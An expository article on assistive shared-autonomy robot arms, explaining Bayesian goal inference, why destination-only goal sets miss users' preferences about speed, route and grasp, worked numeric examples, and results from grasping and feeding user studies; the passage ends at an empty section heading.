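# When a user's goal is about how a task is done: manner, constraints and destinations in assistive goal inference

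## How robots guess a user's goal, and what a goal can leave out

In shared autonomy, a user and an assistant program control a robot together. The user is often a person with a severe motor impairment, and the robot is an arm that can fetch a cup or hold a spoon. The program estimates what the user is trying to do and supplies part of the motion. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* that the traditional name is "shared control", and some researchers use "assistive teleoperation" for much the same thing.

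*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a person using a joystick to steer a robot arm toward a box of tissues. The arm's hand can move along three axes and rotate about three, so a full command contains six numbers, but a typical joystick supplies two or three. Designers usually work around this by dividing the arm's dimensions into control modes that the user switches between, as Gopinath and Argall (2020) describe in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*. One mode might slide the hand across the table, another raise it, and a third turn the wrist. Switching modes tires people and makes them worse at the task. People with more severe impairments can use fewer interfaces, and some are limited to switches in a headrest or a sip-and-puff device, which the user works by blowing into a tube or sucking on it.

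The input is also noisy. *Assistron* (2026), which describes an assistant for joystick users, treats each command as an imperfect measurement of the action the user intended. Gopinath and Argall point out that sparse, low-dimensional input makes the arm move jaggedly, and that jagged motion carries less information about the user's goal. As a result, the assistant has the least information about the goals of the users who most need its help.

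### From joystick input to assistance

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) give the standard statement of the remedy in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*. The robot predicts what the user intends, then blends the user's command with one that serves this intention. Dragan and Srinivasa had worked out the mathematics a year earlier in a conference paper, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012). *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the typical system as goal inference, a robot decision and the blending of two actions.

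The assistant starts with a goal set $G$, which lists every goal it considers possible, such as the tissue box, a mug and a glass of water. A designer can write this list by hand, or software can assemble it from a camera image, as in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026). The assistant assigns each goal a probability. These probabilities sum to one and form its belief, $b$. Without other information, all goals start with the same probability.

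Next, each goal $g$ needs a cost function $C_g$, a rule that gives each motion a number. A lower number means the motion is closer to what the designer thinks a person with that goal would want. In Dragan and Srinivasa's example, the cost depends on the angle between the user's velocity and the direction to the goal. If the goal is the mug, pushing the stick straight at it gets a low number, and pushing away from it gets a high one.

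The costs become probabilities through an assumption about people, the noisily rational user model. It holds that users mostly choose cheap inputs for their goal, sometimes choose worse ones, and choose an input exponentially less often the more it costs:

$$P(u \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_g(s,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{-\beta C_g(s,u')}}$$

Here $s$ is the current state (where the arm and the objects are), $u$ is the user's input, and $C_g(s,u)$ is the cost of making that input in that state if the goal is $g$. The sum runs over all the inputs $u'$ the user could have made, so the probabilities add up to one. $\beta$ sets how reliable the designer assumes the user is. When it is zero, the input is random, and when it is very high, the user almost never errs. Dragan and Srinivasa's version is equivalent to setting $\beta = 1$.

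Bayes' rule then turns each input into a new belief:

$$b_{t+1}(g) = \frac{P(u_t \mid s_t, g)\, b_t(g)}{\sum_{g' \in G} P(u_t \mid s_t, g')\, b_t(g')}$$

The subscript $t$ counts time steps, so $b_t(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ before the input $u_t$ arrives and $b_{t+1}(g)$ is its probability afterwards. The denominator adds up the same product for every goal $g'$ on the list, so that the probabilities sum to one. Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, use this kind of recursive filter to combine several types of non-verbal observation.

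Suppose that only the tissue box and the mug are on the list, at 50% each, and that $\beta = 1$. The user makes a push that costs one unit more under "mug" than under "tissues". If the sums in the user model are about equal for the two goals, the push is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely from someone who wants a tissue as from someone who wants the mug, and the robot's belief moves to 73% for tissues and 27% for the mug. After three such pushes, the belief in tissues is 95%. Only the difference in cost matters, so a push that costs 0.5 under one goal and 1.5 under the other has the same effect as a push that costs 5 and 6, even though the second fits neither goal well.

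*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that the assistant reasons only over the goals in the set, so someone must first make sure that the set includes the user's true goal. The paper's own assistant asks a language model to propose new goals as the task goes on. Misspecification is the case in which nothing the assistant can represent matches what the user wants.

Last comes the blend. The assistant usually takes the most probable goal, computes a command that would bring the arm there, and averages it with the user's, though some assistants help toward all the goals at once:

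$$a = \alpha\, a_R + (1-\alpha)\, a_H$$

The robot executes $a$. The assistant's command is $a_R$, the user's is $a_H$, and $\alpha$, a number from 0 to 1, is the assistant's share of control. At $\alpha = 0$ the user has full control, and at $\alpha = 1$ the assistant does.

Dragan and Srinivasa argued that the robot's share of control should grow with its confidence in its prediction, and they tested two ways of doing this. A timid assistant raised its share gradually and never took full control, while an aggressive one took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Eight students used both to grasp one of two objects on a table. Trials took about 28 seconds on average, and those with a wrong prediction took about 30 seconds longer than those with a right one. When the aggressive assistant headed for the wrong object, users quickly pushed against it to regain control. Dragan and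 Srinivasa estimated from their data that aggressive help is faster overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. A study with eight students and two objects is too small to support such an exact figure, but it is plausible that wrong guesses do more harm when the robot contributes more.

### Destinations, manner and constraints

In that experiment "wrong" meant the wrong object. A person can want a good deal more than an object, though.

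A destination is a goal given as an end state, usually an object to reach, such as a mug or a plate, or a place to arrive at. A manner intention is how the user wants the robot to reach that end state. It may concern speed, grasp or care. For example, someone may want a spoonful of soup to approach their mouth slowly, or want the robot to take a mug by its handle because the tea is hot. The short abstract *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* gives an example of care, in which the user knows that the robot should be more careful near a glass of water than near a box of tissues, but the robot may well lack that information.

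A constraint is a condition that the motion must satisfy at every moment, such as "keep the arm out of the space above the laptop" or "never tilt the glass by more than 15 degrees". Many wishes can be expressed either as constraints or as manner intentions. If a user prefers the arm to stay away from the laptop but would accept a closer pass to save time, that is a manner intention, which can be traded off against other things. It becomes a constraint if the user wants the arm never to come within 20 centimetres. Passing at 19 centimetres is then a violation however much time it saves, and at 21 the distance no longer matters.

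The grasp is a borderline case. A designer can describe "by the handle" as a grasp pose, a position and orientation of the hand from which the object can be gripped, and a grasp pose is an end state. Dragan and Srinivasa speak of the intended goal as "including the exact grasp". Speed can't be described as an end state, since a slow motion and a fast one can end in the same place. The same is true of the laptop case, where what the user cares about happens partway through the motion.

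Blending the user's command with the assistant's can change the manner of a movement even when the assistant has guessed the destination correctly. Suppose the user pushes the spoon toward their mouth at 4 centimetres per second, and the assistant's command for the same destination is 12. If the two commands are weighted equally, the spoon travels at 8, twice the speed the user asked for. The destination doesn't specify a speed, so in practice the 12 comes from whoever wrote the assistant.

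### Where the restriction comes from

In the two formulas, $g$ does not have to be a place. Bayes' rule works for any set of hypotheses that assign probabilities to the user's input, so "to the mug, slowly" can be a hypothesis just as "to the mug" can. Dragan and Srinivasa define the cost function over a whole trajectory $\xi$, and take the probability of a trajectory under a goal to be proportional to $e^{-C_g(\xi)}$. A trajectory contains every position the arm passes through and, if it records time, every speed. Its cost can therefore depend on how high the hand travels or how near it comes to a person, as well as on where it stops. Dragan and Srinivasa also allow the set of goals to be continuous.

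An extended abstract from the same year, Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), goes further by describing manipulation tasks in terms of grasping goals "and possibly constrained trajectories to these goals". It proposes writing the cost as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a motion, such as height above the table. The assistant would adjust the weights to each user, because people in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments moved differently. Some steered over obstacles while others went around them, and some took the direct path while others made progress in one dimension at a time.

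So the restriction to destinations comes from design choices, including what goes on the list of possible goals. According to Fu and colleagues, standard approaches use a static list that the designer specifies, such as the locations of all nearby objects. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) likewise describes the classical approaches as inferring goals from a predefined set. Gopinath and Argall give the usual reason for listing objects, which is that an arm first has to reach and grasp something, so the things within reach are the natural candidates.

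The choice of cost does as much of the work, and less visibly. For a quadratic cost, Dragan and Srinivasa show that the probability of a goal, given the path so far, simplifies to

$$P(g \mid \xi_{S\to U}) \propto P(g)\, \exp\!\big(-C_g(\xi_{S\to U}) - C_g(\xi^*_{U\to g}) + C_g(\xi^*_{S\to g})\big)$$

where $P(g)$ is the probability of the goal before any input, $S$ is the starting point, $U$ is the point the user has reached, $\xi_{S\to U}$ is the path the user took between them, and an asterisk marks the cheapest possible path. The exponent compares the path so far, plus its cheapest completion, with the cheapest path from the start. A goal loses probability if the user is on a costly route to it.

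If the cost is calculated the same way for every goal, as with the sum of squared velocities that Dragan and Srinivasa used, the term $C_g(\xi_{S\to U})$ is identical for all goals and cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. The remaining terms depend only on the starting point, the current point and the candidate goals. If one user swings wide around the laptop and another passes straight over it, but both start at the same place and reach the same place, the assistant's belief is the same for both. Ignoring the route did little harm when the method only had to tell two objects apart. On recordings from the eight students, who were always reaching for the farther object, it picked out the right one for significantly more of the motion than a simpler method that always guessed the nearest. Whatever cost is used, though, the assistant cannot infer a route as part of the goal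 if the candidate goals are only a list of objects.

A second cost function shapes how the robot helps. Dragan and Srinivasa separate goal prediction from trajectory prediction, or predicting how the user would want the arm to move to the predicted goal. Manner belongs in this second step. They suggest that the function could use path length, a compromise between length and distance from obstacles, or a cost learned from people who physically guide the arm along the path they want. Their experiment used path length. With any one fixed function, the robot treats everyone who wants the mug as having the same preference about how the arm gets there.

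### Three ways to represent a goal

A designer who wants the assistant to take account of manner has to choose among three main ways of representing a goal in the program.

- **A list of destinations.** The goal is one entry in $G = \{g_1, \dots, g_n\}$, and the assistant's belief consists of $n$ probabilities. The unknown is where the user wants to go.
- **A cost function with continuous weights.** The goal is a set of weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ in a cost $C_w(\xi) = w_1 f_1(\xi) + \dots + w_k f_k(\xi)$, where each $f_i$ is a feature such as the hand's speed or its distance from the laptop. The unknown is how much the user cares about each feature. The assistant can hold a belief over all possible weights, in which case the sum in Bayes' rule becomes an integral, or it can keep a single best estimate and revise it.
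- **A set of constraints.** The goal, or a part of it, is a set of conditions $h_j(s_t) \le 0$ that must hold at every time $t$. For the glass of water, $h$ could be the tilt in degrees minus 15. The assistant may have to infer from the user's input which conditions apply, or a designer may set them beforehand.

A single robot can use more than one of these. It might choose between two glasses from a list, carry one along a path chosen by weighted cost, and keep its tilt within a fixed limit throughout.

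## A worked example: a detour read as a different destination

In this constructed example, a user takes a detour without making any steering errors, and the assistant has only a list of destinations. The positions were chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

Seen from above, the robot's hand starts at (0, 0). Cup A is straight ahead at (0, 10), with a laptop halfway along at (0, 5). Cup B is to the right at (6, 8), also 10 units from the start. The user wants cup A but doesn't want the arm over the laptop, so they steer for the point (3, 5) and plan to turn toward the cup from there. Each input moves the hand one unit, and for now the assistant only watches.

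Its goal set is A and B, at 0.5 each, and its user model is

$$P(u \mid s, g) \propto e^{5\cos\theta_g}$$

where $\theta_g$ is the angle between the input and the straight line from the hand to cup $g$. The cosine is 1 for a push straight at the cup and falls as the push veers away. In the terms used earlier, the cost is minus the cosine and $\beta$ is 5. The sum over possible inputs is the same for both cups if the user can push equally well in every direction, so it cancels. The form is a current one: Fu and colleagues use the exponential of $\beta(\cos\theta_g + 1)$, and the added 1 cancels too.

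The first input points 31 degrees to the right of cup A and only 6 degrees to the left of cup B. The cosines are 0.857 and 0.995, so the input is $e^{5(0.995-0.857)} \approx 2$ times as likely from someone who wants B, and the belief in B rises to 0.67. Three more inputs in the same direction give these figures:

| Input | Hand before the input | Cosine for A | Cosine for B | Belief in A | Belief in B |
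|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.00, 0.00) | 0.857 | 0.995 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | (0.51, 0.86) | 0.827 | 0.993 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 3 | (1.03, 1.71) | 0.788 | 0.992 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 4 | (1.54, 2.57) | 0.735 | 0.989 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Each input is stronger evidence for B than the one before, because the line from the hand to cup A turns further left as the hand moves right. After four inputs the belief in B is 0.98, although the user never wanted B.

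### What blending does to the hand

During the detour, help toward B does little harm, since B lies in roughly the direction the user is steering. Two more inputs bring the hand to (3.1, 5.1), just past the laptop, and the belief in B to 0.999. Now the user turns toward cup A. That input is strong evidence against B, but it lowers the belief only to 0.97.

Suppose the assistant starts helping at this point. The user's command is 0.54 to the left and 0.84 forward, and the assistant's command, which points straight at B, is 0.71 to the right and 0.70 forward. If the robot's share is 0.5, the hand moves 0.09 to the right and 0.77 forward, which cancels the user's left turn. At a share of 0.8, the hand moves 0.46 to the right. At 0.1, it moves 0.41 to the left and 0.83 forward, only 6 degrees off the user's course. Fu and colleagues set the share at 0.1 once the belief in a goal passes 0.8, so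 that the user can always override the robot.

With equal shares, a second push toward A raises the belief in A to 0.84, and the assistant switches to helping the user reach A. Recovery is quick here because cup A is on the list and the turn is sharp. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a trial in which recovery failed. The user of a real robot arm wanted to open a drawer, but the assistant's list held only a notepad and a roll of tape. Because the notepad lay next to the drawer, the early inputs were consistent with reaching for it, and the assistant's belief in the notepad became very high. When the user kept steering toward the drawer, the user's and assistant's commands opposed each other and the arm got stuck.

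A late turn can be a problem even when the new goal is on the assistant's list of possible goals. In *Robot Trajectron V2*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) tested a navigation assistant with a monkey that steered a simulated robot through a brain implant. When the target jumped to another place midway, the monkey reached it in 67.4% of trials with assistance and 79.7% without. The assistant often already had high confidence in the old target and overrode the late steering. The same assistant raised success rates when the target stayed in place and the monkey had to steer around an obstacle, so the loss came from the change of direction rather than from assistance in general.

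Even an assistant that guessed the right cup could bring the hand closer to the laptop than the user intended. If the assistant had been sure of A from the start, it would have pushed straight ahead. With equal shares, the first step would then be 0.26 to the right and 0.93 forward, and a hand that held this course would pass 1.4 units from the middle of the laptop instead of 3. An assistant that knows about the laptop can do worse. If it plans its own detour around the left side, through (−3, 5), the sideways parts of the two commands cancel and the average points directly at the laptop.

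*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) argued that the weighted average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) found such collisions in simulation, even with a nearly optimal user, when the two commands pointed to opposite sides of an obstacle.

Some assistants don't average. They use the input only to update the belief, then compute the whole motion from the belief. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, worked out that in open space, whatever the user does, the hand can then move only in directions that are mixtures of the directions to the listed goals. From (0, 0), those directions range from straight ahead to 37 degrees to the right. A user could pass the laptop on the right by keeping the belief balanced between the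 cups, but could never pass it on the left.

### Why the belief looks certain

The belief of 0.98 in B depends only on how much better the inputs fit B than A. The two probabilities must sum to one, so B gains whatever A loses, even if the inputs fit B badly. If cup B moves to the other side of the table, to (−6, 8), the belief in A after two of the same inputs is 0.99, although those inputs point 31 and 34 degrees away from A. A is now the right cup, but the belief in it is high only because the inputs fit B even worse.

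*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) studies this behaviour in general. It shows that when the truth is not among the hypotheses, probability concentrates, under suitable conditions, around the hypothesis closest to it. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Evidence can strongly favor one of two hypotheses that are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) takes a fair coin and allows only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or with probability 0.8. If 100 flips give 55 heads, the odds for 0.8 are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. The paper puts the chance of an imbalance on that scale, in either direction, at more than 0.32 however long the run. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*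 (2020) documents similar cases from macroeconomics and neuroscience, in which nearly all the probability lands on one model though other measures of fit show little difference between the candidates.

The belief in B also gets so high in the detour because the assistant applies Bayes' rule as if the four inputs were separate pieces of evidence, when they all carry out one decision, to go around the laptop. If the software read the joystick twice as often along the same four units of path, the belief in B would be 0.9997 instead of 0.98, even though the user had done nothing different. A lower $\beta$ makes the assistant more cautious (with $\beta = 1$ instead of 5, the belief in B after four inputs is 0.68), but it slows down correct inferences just as much.

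Aronson and Short describe the belief as an integrator, which keeps adding up its inputs. A steady input keeps pushing the probabilities of the other goals toward zero, and a user who changes goals needs effort in proportion to what they put into the old one. In the example, two inputs undo six because the turn separates the cups more sharply than the detour did. Aronson and Short propose a leak: the assistant multiplies the accumulated evidence by a number below one before adding each new input. With a factor of 0.8, the belief in B still reaches 0.95 after four inputs, but the first push toward A lowers it to 0.55, compared with 0.97 without the leak. Fu and colleagues cap every belief at 0.95, which has a similar effect. Both measures make the mistake easier to reverse but don't prevent it.

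*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) argues that keeping careful track of uncertainty would not help, because methods that do this estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. The assistant could measure whether any known goal fits, as in the pouring case later on, but here that check would probably pass, because all four inputs point within 9 degrees of cup B. Fu and colleagues withhold help when the input points away from every goal, with all the cosines below zero, and none of the four inputs comes close to that. A detour that happens to run toward another object gives no sign that something is missing from the list.

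### Adding the detour to the list

The obvious repair is to add a third hypothesis, "A, passing to the right of the laptop", under which the user steers toward (3, 5) and then toward the cup. All three hypotheses start with a probability of one third. The user's inputs have a cosine of exactly 1 under the new hypothesis. After the same four inputs, the probabilities are about 0.53 for the new hypothesis, 0.46 for B and 0.01 for A by the straight line.

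That is a much better description of what the assistant can know, since someone heading for B and someone going around the laptop would have made nearly the same four pushes. However, the longer list delays help. With the short list, an assistant that waits for a belief of 0.8 would have started helping after the second input, toward the wrong cup. With the longer list, it is still waiting after six inputs, with the beliefs at 0.58 and 0.42. The seventh input, the turn toward A, raises the belief in A to 0.99.

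The result depends partly on the starting probabilities. If each hypothesis gets one third, cup A starts with two thirds of the probability because it appears on the list twice. If the designer instead gives each cup one half and splits A's half between the two routes, the beliefs after four inputs are 0.63 for B and 0.37 for the detour.

The designer also has to choose the passing distance. The third hypothesis fits perfectly because it contains the exact point the user is steering for, which a designer would have to guess. If the designer guesses (2, 5) instead and goes back to equal thirds, B leads again, by 0.61 to 0.38. The assistant is still far less sure of B than it was with two hypotheses, so a roughly right entry helps. But "passing to the right" covers a range of distances, and one entry represents only one of them.

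### Speed and the length of the list

Some manners would gain nothing from an entry of their own, because the user model cannot register them. The cosine of the angle between an input $u$ and the direction $v$ to a cup is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

and if the user pushes a fifth as hard, the top and the bottom of the fraction shrink by the same factor. A gentle push and a full one in the same direction have the same effect on the belief, so "A, slowly" and "A, quickly" keep their starting probabilities relative to each other for as long as the task lasts.

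If the assistant reads the joystick at a fixed rate, a user who slows down out of caution near the laptop makes it more confident in the wrong cup per unit of distance. Someone who moves a fifth of a unit per input makes five inputs where the first user made one, so after the hand has travelled one unit along the detour, the assistant's belief in B is 0.98 rather than 0.67.

A designer can include the strength of the input in the cost function, but what the assistant learns from it depends on the baseline used for comparison. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) gives the angle a weight of 0.7 and the strength 0.3, and compares the strength with an optimum that falls as the hand gets closer to the goal. This is reasonable for telling destinations apart, because people do slow down as they arrive. In the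 detour it would add to the error, because a wish to go slowly would count as a sign that the user is nearly there. After four inputs the hand is 6.0 units from B and 6.9 from A, so B has the lower optimum, and a push gentler than both optima fits B better.

Real assistants can also set their own pace, like the one in the spoon example. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), the assistant commands the arm to move straight toward the goal at its maximum speed of 0.1 metres per second until the hand is very close.

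Listing manners also makes the goal set grow quickly. With 5 destinations and 4 yes-or-no manners, such as slowly, level, with a light grip and clear of the laptop, there are $5 \times 2^4 = 80$ hypotheses. A fifth manner doubles this to 160. If the four manners have three settings each instead of two, there are 405.

A computer can easily update 80 probabilities, but most of the 80 hypotheses make identical predictions. Of the four manners, only keeping clear of the laptop changes the direction of the input, so the hypotheses fall into 10 groups of 8 whose members the likelihood can't separate. With equal priors, no single hypothesis can exceed a probability of one eighth, and an assistant that waits for 0.8 never helps. It could add up the probabilities for each cup and act on the total, but that would identify only the cup, not the manner. Continuous weights avoid multiplying the hypotheses,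 because four features need only four numbers however finely the user's wishes vary, and a constraint on passing distance needs only the distance. The assistant would still need a user model in which those numbers change the predicted inputs.

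## Grasping a cup when the assistant accepts any grasp

A grasp should be easier to include in a list of destinations than a route or a speed, because a grasp pose is itself an end state. The method in this section includes several grasp poses for each object, but it assumes that the user has no preference among them.

### Helping toward several goals at once

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, started from a weakness of blending: on a crowded table, an assistant that waits until it is confident in one goal may give no help until the hand has almost arrived. Their assistant helps from the start, because it looks for the action with the lowest expected cost over its whole belief:

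$$Q(b,a,u) = \sum_{g} b(g)\, Q_g(x,a,u)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's state, $u$ is the user's input and $a$ is an action the robot could take. If the goal is $g$, $Q_g(x,a,u)$ is the cost of taking that action now and then finishing the task as well as possible. The assistant weights each goal's cost by its belief in that goal and moves in the direction that lowers the total fastest. In the version Javdani and colleagues tested, the robot executes the sum of the user's command and the assistant's, so neither has a fixed share of control.

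Suppose a tissue box and a mug are both ahead of the hand, one to the left and one to the right, and the assistant assigns each a 0.5 probability of being the user's goal. Moving forward brings the hand closer to both, so the assistant moves forward. Moving sideways would bring the hand closer to one object but take it equally far from the other, so the assistant leaves that to the user until one goal becomes more likely. If the hand is exactly between the two objects, no direction brings it closer to both, and the assistant does nothing.

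The exact problem is harder than the formula suggests, because a perfect assistant would also consider how each action affects what it learns later. This makes it a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the state (here, the user's goal) is hidden. Such problems are generally intractable. Hindsight optimization approximates the solution by calculating costs as if the goal would become known at the next time step. The assistant therefore never moves the arm just to find out how the user reacts. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, because users would probably find such tests frustrating. They also assume that users steer as if there were no assistance, although some users adapt to it.

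### Objects and grasp poses

In this method, a goal is an object, and each object has a set of grasp poses, which the paper calls "targets". One illustration uses a ball with 16 of them. Javdani and colleagues assume that any of a goal's targets "are acceptable to a user with that goal".

Each grasp pose $\kappa$ has its own remaining cost $V_\kappa(x)$, the cost of getting the hand from its present state to that pose. For assistance, the remaining cost of the object is that of its cheapest pose:

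$$V_g(x) = \min_{\kappa} V_\kappa(x)$$

To predict the goal, the method replaces the minimum with a soft minimum, $-\log \sum_\kappa e^{-V_\kappa(x)}$. The pose with the lowest $V_\kappa(x)$ still counts most, but the others contribute a little, since users sometimes choose a grasp with a higher value.

Assuming that any grasp will do is reasonable for many tasks. If someone wants to move a ball from the table to a box, any firm grip works, and the nearest one saves time. The assumption also allows for people who change their minds about the grip. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017; journal publication 2018), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues assume that the user's goal is fixed but that the place where the user grasps the object can change. Accepting any grasp fails when someone wants to hold a cup by the handle because the tea is hot.

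### The rim and the handle

In this constructed example, seen from above, the hand is at (0, 0), a pose for grasping the mug by its rim is at (0, 6), and a pose for grasping it by the handle is at (8, 6), all in centimetres. Cost is the remaining distance, ignoring wrist rotation, so it is 6 for the rim grasp and 10 for the handle grasp. The only two goals, the mug and a tissue box at (−8, 6), each start with a probability of 0.5. The user wants the handle and pushes straight toward it, one centimetre per input, while the assistant only watches for now.

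After one input, the assistant's belief in the mug is 0.71, and after three it is 0.92. It correctly infers the object, because each push brings the hand closer to both the rim and the handle and farther from the tissue box. But after three inputs, the hand is 4.8 centimetres from the rim and 7.0 from the handle. The rim is still the lowest-cost pose, so if the assistant starts to help, it pulls toward the rim, 83 degrees off the user's course. The user's pushes have also strengthened this pull, because a higher belief in the mug gives the mug's cost more weight.

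Which pose is easiest to reach depends only on the position of the hand, however clearly the user's input points at the handle. The handle becomes easier to reach than the rim once the hand has moved more than 4 centimetres to the right. Without help, the user moves it that far in five inputs. If the assistant is already certain that the user wants the mug and adds a pull half as strong as the user's push, it takes seven. If the pull is as strong as the push, the hand stops about 2.2 centimetres from the rim pose, with the user pushing right and the assistant pulling left.

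The cost function that Javdani and colleagues used would ease this standoff. The pull is constant far from a pose, but within a set distance it weakens as the hand gets closer, so that users can adjust the final pose. If the weakening starts more than 4 centimetres from the pose, the user in the example gets past the line, though against resistance.

The soft minimum doesn't solve the problem either, because at each step it weights the poses by the hand's current position, without using a record of which grasp the earlier inputs pointed to. At the start, the rim grasp gets $e^{10-6} \approx 55$ times the weight of the handle grasp. After three pushes straight at the handle, the rim grasp still gets about 9 times the weight.

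### Listing the grasps as separate goals

Suppose the designer instead lists the rim, the handle and the tissue box as three goals, each with a probability of one third. After the same three inputs, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.85 to the handle, 0.14 to the rim and 0.01 to the tissue box. Its pull, weighted by these probabilities, now points within about 10 degrees of the user's course. The assistant accumulates evidence about the grasp just as it does about the object, so the user no longer has to drag the hand past the midpoint.

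Separate entries work less well for people who don't mind how the robot holds the mug. With the minimum, the assistant can head for one pose immediately, whereas with separate entries it has to wait for signs of a preference that these users don't have. Until then, it pulls toward a mixture of the two poses, which can be useless because a wrist turned halfway between a grasp from above and a grasp from the side may fit neither.

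The list of goals also grows, as it did with manners, since three objects with 16 poses each make 48 goals. Hindsight optimization handles many similar entries better than an assistant that waits for one of them to reach 0.8, because neighbouring poses require movement in nearly the same direction. A designer could also sort the poses into groups, such as "handle" and "rim", and take the minimum only within each group. Three objects with two groups each would need six entries. But the designer would have to decide in advance which differences between grasps matter to users, and a hammer would need different groups from a mug.

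As with speed, giving each grasp a separate entry doesn't help if the user can't indicate the difference through the input. If two grasps differ only in wrist angle, a user whose joysticks don't turn the wrist can't show which one they want.

### The grasping study

Users in the 2015 experiment were in that position. Javdani and colleagues recruited ten people with experience in robotics who hadn't used the system before. Each picked up a canteen, a block and a glass, once with hindsight optimization and once with a blending assistant modelled on Dragan and Srinivasa's. One joystick moved the hand in the horizontal plane, another raised and lowered it, and a button closed it. The assistant controlled the hand's rotation. A trial ended when the hand closed, so the experiment didn't record whether people got the grasp they would have chosen.

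With hindsight optimization, people grasped the objects faster (F(1,9) = 12.98, p = 0.006) and with less joystick input (F(1,9) = 7.76, p = 0.021). However, they didn't prefer it. On a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimization, with 4 as neutral, the average preference was 2.90. When people rated how much they would like to use each system, blending averaged 4.90 out of 7 and hindsight optimization 4.10. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study found at most weak evidence of a preference for blending, the simpler system. This still surprised Javdani and colleagues, because earlier work had linked shorter task times with more satisfied users, and these users had noticed that they were faster.

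To find out why, Javdani and colleagues looked at how users had steered. Those who liked the new system had often changed their strategy. One never pushed along one of the three axes, because the assistant was already moving in that direction toward all the objects. This user supplied only enough input to pick out the right one. Users who preferred blending often pushed against the assistance.

The paper plots one such user's input during a trial, alongside the help the assistant gave and the help it would have given if it had known which object the user wanted. The input sometimes opposed both, especially along one axis. Javdani and colleagues took this as a sign that the cost function "didn't accomplish the task in the way the user wanted". Even so, this user finished faster than with blending.

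The third curve shows that the user's input opposed the help for the correct object as well as the actual help, so a wrong guess about the object cannot explain the conflict at those moments. The user may have preferred a different grasp, but a preference for another route or speed could also explain it. The assistant could easily have moved closer to another object than the user liked, because its cost function depended only on distance to the grasp poses and ignored collisions.

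### Loss of control as a rival explanation

The user may also not have minded the motion itself but wanted to do the steering. One participant admitted to getting faster with practice but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". In their longer paper on the same experiment, Javdani and colleagues added a test of the survey answers, which showed that people felt significantly more in control with blending (p = 0.007). The two systems differed less on whether the robot did what the user wanted. Javdani and colleagues concluded that the robot moved as some users wanted even though those users didn't feel in control. For them, loss of control explains the dislike better than a wrong grasp or route does.

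A third possibility is that users gave opposing inputs to slow the robot down. The robot added its own motion to the user's, so a person who found the combined motion too fast had to push backwards. Several users commented that they had to compensate for the assistant in their inputs, and one complained of unplanned motion. If so, the disagreement would be about speed, which is also a matter of manner, and not about the choice of grasp.

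One plotted trial can't settle the question. The paper describes opposition as common among users who preferred blending but gives no count, and a trace of joystick input can't show a disagreement about the wrist angle when the joysticks don't control it. A better test would have asked people before each trial how they wanted to hold the object, and checked whether they opposed the assistance more when the nearest grasp wasn't the one they wanted. Javdani and colleagues called for more detailed studies of what causes the dissatisfaction, and suggested learning a cost function for each user.

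### The feeding study

The longer paper added an experiment in which people liked the same method. Javdani and colleagues asked 23 able-bodied people to use a commercially available assistive arm to position a fork above one of three bites of food. When the user signalled that the fork was in place, the robot speared the bite on its own. The joystick had two axes, so users had to switch between three control modes. Each person tried direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy five times each.

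People were again faster and used less effort with hindsight optimization than with blending, and this time they also speared the intended bite more often. They felt less in control than with blending (p < 0.001) but still liked hindsight optimization better (p = 0.012) and ranked it higher (p = 0.006), so losing control is not enough to make people reject an assistant.

Javdani and colleagues attribute the difference from the first study to having to turn the fork to point downward. This took several mode switches and came at the start, when the blending assistant's confidence was still too low for it to help. Its help began after 29.4 seconds on average, whereas a typical trial with hindsight optimization took 18.5 seconds in total. Eight of the 22 people in the analysis never switched modes with hindsight optimization.

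The result also fits the idea that manner matters. A fork has to point down to spear food, whichever bite the user wants, so the assistant held it the way the user would. A mug can be held in several sensible ways, and the assistant may choose one the user doesn't want. But the two studies also differed in task difficulty, robot and joystick, so comparing them can't show which difference changed people's minds.

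When users did disagree with the assistant about the pose, the conflict resembled the one in the mug example, on a smaller scale. The camera sometimes located a bite slightly wrongly, and when users tried to correct the fork's position, the assistant kept moving it back to the wrong spot. The user wanted a pose slightly away from the one in the program, and the assistant could not represent it. Some people managed the correction anyway, and Javdani and colleagues suggest that the assistant should detect such moments and reduce its help.

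### Grasps that depend on what comes next

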